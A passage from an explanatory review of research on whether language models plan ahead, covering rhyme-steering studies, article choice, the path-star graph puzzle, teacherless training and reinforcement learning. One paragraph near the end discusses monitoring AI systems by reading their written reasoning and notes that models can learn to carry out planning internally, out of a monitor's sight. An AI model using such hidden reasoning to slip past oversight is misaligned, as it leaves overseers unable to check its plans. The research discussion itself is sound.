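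All 23 models reproduced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence that every model prepares for its rhyme, but part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Lines ending in "-ain" are often about rain or pain, so a vector averaged over such lines could encode those subjects as well as the sound. A model steered toward weather would be likely to end a line with "rain" even if it had not planned the rhyme.

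Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 985 first lines and used transcoders to find features for rhyming sounds at the end of each. They suppressed these features and amplified those of another rhyme. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest rhymes correctly about 60% of the time without the intervention. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

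Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new words made the new rhyme easier to reach. They kept the steering on and had each model finish two lines, the one it had written under steering and the one it had written before. Each model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the changed words had not helped. The models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward. However, the two studies measured slightly different things. The other study removed the first line and the steering, so even a small contribution from the remaining words could show up. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering already pushed the model strongly toward the new rhyme, which made any added effect of the words harder to detect.

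The Qwen3 models seem to retrieve the rhyming sound late. Near the end of the second line, features for the approaching line end activate and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the sound. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features near the start of the line, most models produced the rhyme more than two tokens early. When they suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 models depend on the last word and not on the line break.

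Even the models that use the line break may prepare only near the end of the line. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme into the second line. In four couplets, changing only these heads recovered 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the choice of phrase. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the next word only toward the end of the second line. In the brick house example, the versions with and without steering differed only in the last few words.

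Hanna and Ameisen found hints of similar short-range planning in Qwen-3. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word such as "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". They also amplified such features while the models continued simple children's stories. The largest model sometimes introduced phrases such as "had a recurring dream", but only about 10% of its outputs contained the intended word, made sense and had wording that led up to it.

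### Choosing "an" for "accountant"

The clearest evidence of backward planning in open models involves a much shorter distance, from "a" or "an" to the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

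At the word "is" in "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature for "accountant" was already active. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in examples the models had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in examples the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

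"Accountant" influences the choice of "an" mostly through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an", rather than by directly raising the probability of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention with all other features frozen, so that "accountant" could affect the output only directly, the effect was much weaker. Changing randomly selected features did not reproduce the improvement.

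The pattern extends beyond articles. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model must work out that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are". The larger Qwen-3 models did this, and changing their features for the answer changed the verb. In ten Chinese sentences, the researchers swapped features for the upcoming noun to see whether the measure word before it, which must match the noun, would change too. It changed as expected in 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52% for the strongest. Results were poor for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

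Maar and colleagues report a related effect in all 23 of their models. They wrote questions that suggested one of two answers, such as "eye" or "heart", and steered the models at the question mark. Steering toward "heart" made the models write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with frozen features. A vector that separates questions about eyes from questions about hearts may also contain a preference for one of the articles, so the article could change without the noun causing it.

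### Several endings at once

None of these interventions shows that a model compares possible endings before choosing one. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature led it to use "habit" instead. But both features could be active because the words rhyme with "grab it", without the model working out which would make the better line.

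Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for alternatives more systematically, using the mutual information between compressed codes for different parts of a model's computation. If $A$ is the code for what the model computes before it writes and $B$ is the code for a possible continuation, their mutual information is

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Suppose each code has two equally common values. If $A$ always determines $B$, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It falls to about 0.13 if the two match in three cases out of four, and to zero if they are unrelated. The measure depends on how many codes the researchers allow, so they only compare measurements from the same experiment.

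Models carried more or less information about unused correct answers depending on task difficulty and model quality. A model could carry this information without comparing the answers, for example by representing several routes through a graph and then following one by default. The method measures averages over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether a model compared two continuations in a particular case.

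The training objective made less difference than the task. Models trained to predict several future tokens were only modestly less short-sighted than models trained to predict the next token. In both, the next token depended most on the last layers and on computations at recent positions, although earlier text still contributed.

### Forecasts and plans

If someone can predict a rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, that may not mean the model has already chosen the word. The first line of a couplet fixes the sound of the rhyme and narrows the subject, so an observer with access to that state might correctly guess "rabbit" before the model has settled on it, just as you can predict a friend's order at a restaurant before the friend has looked at the menu.

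In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes could not predict a token eight places ahead any better than word frequencies could. They did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, so rhyming does lead models to encode more information than usual about upcoming words. In Gemma 3, the advantage of the line break over the next position grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. Probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but those models did not rely on that information.

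Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in prose. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, including a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, a probe could identify the coming animal fairly well from the state at the end of the prompt. They then replaced that state in every layer with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one. The rest of the sentence also gave little sign that the model was preparing for a particular animal, since a description such as "small, curious" fits a fox but fits many other animals equally well.

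A model can also represent the right word and fail to prepare for it. The Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes had features for "accountant" but still wrote "a" instead of "an". Amplifying the planning features often corrected the article, so these models had part of the mechanism, but it was too weak to overcome their tendency to write the more common word. Smaller models produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

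Interventions can also give misleading evidence, because a strong artificial change to a model's state can have an effect that the natural state doesn't. Ma and Rui raise this possibility for Gemma 3 27B, where the rhyme at the line break might influence the output only when researchers insert it. This objection applies less to suppressing a feature that is already active, as with "rabbit" and "accountant".

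### Base models and tuned models

Even clear evidence of planning may not show that next-token training produced it. Developers usually pretrain a base model on large amounts of text, then turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions and often with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning in particular may further encourage planning. The table lists the kind of model each study used and the strongest evidence it found.

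| Study | Models | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tuned assistant | A chosen rhyme changed the words leading up to it |
| Maar and colleagues | 11 base, 12 tuned | The rhyme or answer could be steered in advance, and earlier words changed too |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Tuned; base versions only in a comparison of accuracy | Later words determined articles and verbs; rhymes affected the ending but did not clearly improve the words before it |
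| Ma and Rui | Not stated | One model used rhyme information stored at the line break |
| Jacopin | Base | Interventions worked only when the rhyme was due |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Next-token and multi-token training compared | Models carried information about later tokens and unused answers |

The most detailed evidence of a model writing toward a later word therefore comes from tuned models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the hardest case to interpret, because outsiders cannot compare it with its base version or check which objectives it was trained on.

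Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and generally scored higher on the planning measures, so later training seems to strengthen the behaviour. But it did not create all of it, because steering at the last word also worked in base models. Steering at the line break worked in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so those two models had already learned to store information about a rhyme before starting the line that had to rhyme.

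Later training made little difference to Qwen-3's choice of article. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly slightly more often than their tuned versions. Only the tuned models, however, reliably chose "is". The base models could do the subtraction but often didn't use the answer to choose the verb. The researchers suggest that the article task resembles pretraining text, while the verb task involves the kind of arithmetic that later training emphasises. They measured only the base models' accuracy, so these models may choose "an" by a different mechanism from the tuned ones.

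Some developers, including DeepSeek, now add multi-token losses during pretraining, so a base model may not have been trained on next-token prediction alone. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in their comparison by varying the objective themselves, but they did not test whether the models used information about later tokens to choose the words in between.

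## Does the graph failure carry over to large models and ordinary text?

Base models trained on ordinary text can usually choose "an" before "accountant", so such text can teach at least a little lookahead. Whether longer plans run into the path-star failure depends on how far they share the features that make the puzzle so hard:

- An early token depends on later ones.
- The later tokens become easy to predict once the earlier ones are visible.
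- The training data contains no easier versions of the problem.
- Nothing sets out the plan before the early token.

Changing any one of these conditions can be enough for some models to succeed. Reversing the path means the first token no longer depends on later ones. Teacherless training hides the earlier answer tokens from the model, intermediate goals give it easier versions of the task, and a written trace back from the goal puts the plan in the text.

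### The double-agent story

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the failure extends to fiction, and illustrate this with a plot. Two friends, Alex and Bob, want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly turns on Alex but fails to thwart him. Alex decides that Bob is evil too and defeats him. With his final words, Bob reveals that he is a double agent who had orders to defeat Alex. He obeyed to keep the king's trust but failed on purpose. He also passes on secrets from the king's inner circle, which Alex uses to defeat the king.

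The writer must have had Bob's explanation in mind when describing the failed attack. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained only on stories without annotations, however many, would learn the two in the wrong order. Once the attack and the confession are visible, the model can predict the explanation by simple deduction, so it would learn nothing more about the attack from predicting that passage. It would then learn to treat the attack as an arbitrary event. In its own stories, it would insert arbitrary betrayals and contrive explanations for them.

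They present this as speculation and say it would be hard to test. Frydenlund objected in 2025 that they had not tested it empirically. In their story comparisons, Hu and colleagues and Thankaraj and colleagues mostly gave the model an ending to write toward, so the results provide little evidence about whether it would have planned one itself.

The failed attack does depend on the later explanation, but the earlier events may not make that explanation easy to predict. In the path-star task, one lookup reduces the loss on the next node to zero. In the story, Bob might instead be under a spell, or the king might be holding his family hostage, so some loss remains even for a model that has read everything up to that point. A model could reduce that loss by registering, during the attack, that Bob is fighting suspiciously badly, so training would still reward some preparation.

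Easier versions of the problem are also common. Jokes, anecdotes and very short mysteries set up a reveal only a few sentences before it comes. Plot summaries and reviews often state the twist outright, sometimes before the events that lead to it. Large models train on this kind of text as well as on novels, so the conjecture as stated doesn't cover these models.

Frydenlund doubts the conjecture for a similar reason. Minor changes to the graph puzzle made it learnable, and he attributes this to the smaller problems that the changes supplied. He concludes that complex tasks will show the failure much less strongly or not at all. He also suspects that graph puzzles are unusually hard because their nodes have no meaning. Nothing about the label 8 connects it to 2, whereas many other texts connect a spy with a king's secrets.

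But Frydenlund's fixes stopped working as the graph's arms grew longer. Training on short anecdotes might therefore fail to teach a model to plan the plot of a whole novel. He also warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search problems in natural data, and that warning applies to his optimistic conclusion as much as to the pessimistic one.

### Proofs and code

Textbook proofs usually present their steps in the order that is easiest to check, which is often not the order in which somebody found them. To show that $x^2+4x+5$ is always positive, a proof might rewrite it as $x^2+4x+4+1$, then as $(x+2)^2+1$, and only at the end point out that a square is never negative, which is the reason for splitting 5 into 4 + 1.

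In some proofs, early steps depend on later ones. *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training* (An, Imani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the delayed insight issue and reports it in about one in six of the nontrivial proofs in the first two chapters of a graduate analysis textbook.

One experiment tested the effect of order by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 short proofs in propositional logic, with the steps either in their natural order or reversed. Success on new theorems was 11 percent higher with the better order. Reversing every step is a much larger change than delaying one insight, so the experiment shows that order matters but not how much the usual textbook order lowers success.

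Splitting 5 into 4 + 1 in a proof makes the next line easy to predict, much as the true previous node does in a path-star. But proofs also differ from path-stars because many school exercises use the same trick in one or two lines, and some proofs begin with their strategy.

Early lines of code can also depend on later ones. A programmer may create an empty set at the top of a function because a loop further down will use it to detect duplicates. But the set's purpose is often already clear from the function's name or an opening comment, and in many short functions the loop comes right after the set. Code therefore seems less likely than a novel to reproduce the failure, although this is an inference from how people write programs, not an experimental result.

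### Inventing something new

In the path-star task, the prompt determines the correct answer, whereas a storyteller has to invent the ending as well as prepare for it. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four tasks closer to storytelling, in which a model has to produce something both valid and new.

In sibling discovery, a hidden graph links each parent node to several children. Every training example names two children and then the parent they share, and the model has to generate new examples of the same kind. The researchers compare this to the riddle "What shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer comes last, but whoever writes the riddle needs it first to connect spies with shoes. In triangle discovery, the model has to name three nodes that are all linked to one another. In the other two tasks, it has to produce a shuffled list of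 edges that would form a single circle or a single line once reordered.

The score rewards originality and variety together:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{distinct outputs that are valid and absent from the training data}}{\text{all outputs}}.$$

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are valid. If 40 of those are copies of training examples and 5 of the other 20 are repeats, the score is 0.15.

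Nagarajan and colleagues expect next-token training to do poorly on sibling discovery because of another Clever Hans cheat. Once both children are visible, the parent is the node linked to both, so predicting it doesn't teach the model to choose a parent first. Instead, the model has to learn which children can follow which. For a parent with 50 children, choosing the parent first requires learning 50 links, while going from child to child requires about 2,500 ordered pairs. The model can still learn the task but needs far more data, so the researchers describe their result as data inefficiency, in contrast to the complete breakdown on path-stars.

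Fine-tuning Gemma, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, on a mixture of next-token and teacherless training produced higher scores on all four tasks than next-token training alone, by a factor of nearly five on sibling and triangle discovery. The model also copied its training data much less. Among small models, a diffusion model with about 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size. Teacherless training gave the small transformer much smaller gains or none, as in the path-star experiments.

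These comparisons favoured next-token training in one respect, because the researchers chose Gemma's learning rate to suit it. The researchers also used an unusual technique in which they began each training example with a meaningless random string, then prompted each output with a new string at test time. Without these strings, Gemma produced almost nothing original under either objective, even when the researchers sampled its tokens at random. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how original an ordinary chat model would be.

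The tasks also show a limit of methods that reorder the text. Putting the parent first would make sibling discovery easy, but no order helps with triangles, circles or lines, because every part of the answer has to fit all the others. If the events of a good plot constrain one another in the same way, training on stories in reverse would not help much.

A small test on ordinary text found a weaker effect. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and measured how much five summaries of the same article varied. At equal quality, the larger models trained with the teacherless objective wrote slightly more varied summaries on one dataset. Smaller models showed no such gain, and on a second dataset the gain was not always noticeable. Summaries leave little room for invention, so these results are weak evidence about fiction. The researchers also expect the gap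 on their artificial tasks to narrow as the training set grows, and large models train on far more text.

### How far large models look ahead without writing

Large pretrained models have already learned much that might help with a graph puzzle. Xu and colleagues measured how much this prior learning helps when a model has to name the first node without writing out any reasoning first. Their graphs had 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms, and they trained each model on arms of a single length so that it could not learn from shorter ones.

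Because guessing is easier with fewer arms, they converted accuracy into a skill score. For a graph with $k$ arms,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. With five arms, 60% accuracy gives a skill of 0.5. The table averages skill over the five numbers of arms tested. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they tested it only through prompts, with its hidden reasoning turned off.

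| Model | Preparation | Arms of 3 nodes | Arms of 4 | Arms of 5 | Arms of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | None | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| | Three examples in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| | Three examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| | Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
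| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| | Three examples in the prompt | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 also beat chance on arms of seven nodes, but not on arms of eight. Xu and colleagues credit it with arms of only five nodes when the prompt had no examples, because they required a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that guessing would do as well. That threshold may be too strict, since GPT-5.4 scored above chance on arms of six nodes for every number of arms. With ten arms, it solved 25 of 100 problems, one short of the threshold, while guessing would solve about 10.

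Greater size helped more with the number of arms than with their length. On graphs with ten arms of three nodes, Xu and colleagues' 1.6-million-parameter transformer did not even learn that the answer must be a neighbour of the start. Fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters or more had no trouble with these graphs. But the longest arms that any model learned through training rose only from three nodes to five.

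The limit of five is uncertain. GPT-4o learned arms of length five on every graph except the one with four arms, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model learned arms of length four on every graph except the one with two. Fewer arms should not make the problem harder, so these gaps probably reflect luck in training. The researchers report only one score per setting, and they trained GPT-4o on 100 examples and the largest Qwen models on 2,000, compared with 200,000 for GPT-2 Large in the 2024 experiments. More data might raise the limit, although Xu and colleagues doubt it because performance fell abruptly from nearly perfect to chance.

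These models needed only a few examples for arms of four, which suggests that pretraining had already taught them something useful. Bachmann and Nagarajan allowed for this in 2024 by listing relevant earlier training as an exception to their search argument.

The models could also trace longer arms than they could learn to trace from scratch. Some of those trained on arms of five remained above chance on arms of up to eight, even though training directly on arms of six, seven or eight taught them nothing. When they got longer arms wrong, they often chose a node further along the correct arm, as if they had traced back from the goal but stopped too soon. Such nodes made up 95% of the smallest Qwen model's errors. So the models' depth is only part of the difficulty. Learning the method is harder than extending it to longer arms, which is also why shorter practice problems help so much.

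These results apply to ordinary text only if its later tokens help as little as those in the path-star task. Xu and colleagues removed the later nodes from the answer, so their experiment shows what large models can learn once a cheat has made later tokens useless as supervision, but not how often that happens in practice. They note that real tasks such as theorem proving and programming may offer local clues that star graphs lack.

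### Writing the plan first

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to complete the whole trace before producing a token. On the graph with start 4 and goal 7, it can write 7, 2, 8, as in reversed training, and then answer 8. Teacher forcing no longer causes trouble, because the true previous token is now a step toward the answer. The easy rule of looking up the edge that leads into 2 is also the correct way to find 8.

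The steps help because they come before the answer. The original path-star answer contains the same nodes, but they come after the first node, too late to help the model choose it. Putting the steps first let Xu and colleagues' models solve 20-step problems, although the small transformer still failed on some graphs with many arms.

A model can also turn written steps into internal ones. Xu and colleagues first trained the small transformer to write 7, 2, 8, then only 2, 8, and finally only 8. After this training, it could find the first node without writing any steps first on graphs with two arms of up to six nodes, up from three. On graphs with more arms, it still failed when the arms were longer than three nodes.

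Xu and colleagues see their findings as encouraging for people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. A model that can't complete a long plan internally has to write part of it down, where an overseer can read it. But the evidence for this limit on internal planning comes from one kind of graph, and both GPT-5.4's results and the training that removed written steps show that the limit can change.

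Written reasoning works well here because the researchers knew the right steps and could supply them. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that anyone could supply such steps for a loosely structured task such as writing a story.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to supply the steps. The model writes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. If $\hat r$ is an attempt and $R(\hat r)$ its reward, the average update follows

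$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat r)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \mathrm{LM}_\theta(\hat r_i;\,p,\,\hat r_{<i})\right].$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan pointed out in 2024 that training a model with feedback on its own text has the same form as teacher forcing. They also doubted that it could teach planning to a model with no ability to plan. Such a model may give almost no probability to the right plan among exponentially many alternatives, and feedback can't reinforce a plan that the model never generates.

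In the path-star task, correct answers aren't actually rare. A model that guesses among five arms and then uses the Clever Hans cheat reaches the goal a fifth of the time. What it lacks is the calculation that would tell it which arm to choose. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the correct first node on a particular graph. If the rest of the path follows automatically and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is $q$, and

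$$\nabla_\theta\, q = q\,\nabla_\theta \log q .$$

Rewarding correct paths produces the same update as ordinary training on the first node alone, multiplied by $q$, which is 1/5 for a model guessing among five arms. It would therefore give GPT-2 Large no information beyond that in the first-node training, which had already left the model at chance.

Written reasoning changes this, because the model can try different traces. Suppose the trace takes four steps. A model that chooses at random among 10 rules at each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing the correct trace. If earlier training has made the right rule 50% likely at each step, the chance is 1 in 16. A correct trace always earns the reward, while a guess among five arms earns it only a fifth of the time, so reinforcement learning can come to favour the trace. The 2024 argument therefore depends on how likely the right steps already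 are when reinforcement learning begins.

In Xu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the base versions of the larger Qwen models beat chance on arms of three nodes before any training on the task, which suggests that large pretrained models already have some ability to solve it. But without such training, none of the Qwen models they tested beat chance on arms of six when they had to answer directly. Reinforcement learning would therefore have little ability to build on at that length if the model had to plan internally, unless it had first learned to solve shorter arms. Xu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, because it usually lets a model write out its reasoning, and they wanted to rule that out.

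It may be harder to reward a model for original answers than for correct ones. Nagarajan and colleagues note that written reasoning and reinforcement learning are designed to improve a single answer, and that it is unclear how to adapt them to produce many different, original ones. They also question whether writing thoughts out is an efficient way to search for ideas, since a model might have to list an enormous number of candidates.

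Developers of frontier models combine next-token pretraining with written reasoning and reinforcement learning. When such a model successfully plans a long proof or program, any of the three may have contributed, so the result doesn't by itself show what next-token training taught the model. Xu and colleagues turned off written reasoning in GPT-5.4, but that doesn't fully separate the three contributions, because earlier training on written steps may have taught the model to carry out some of them internally.
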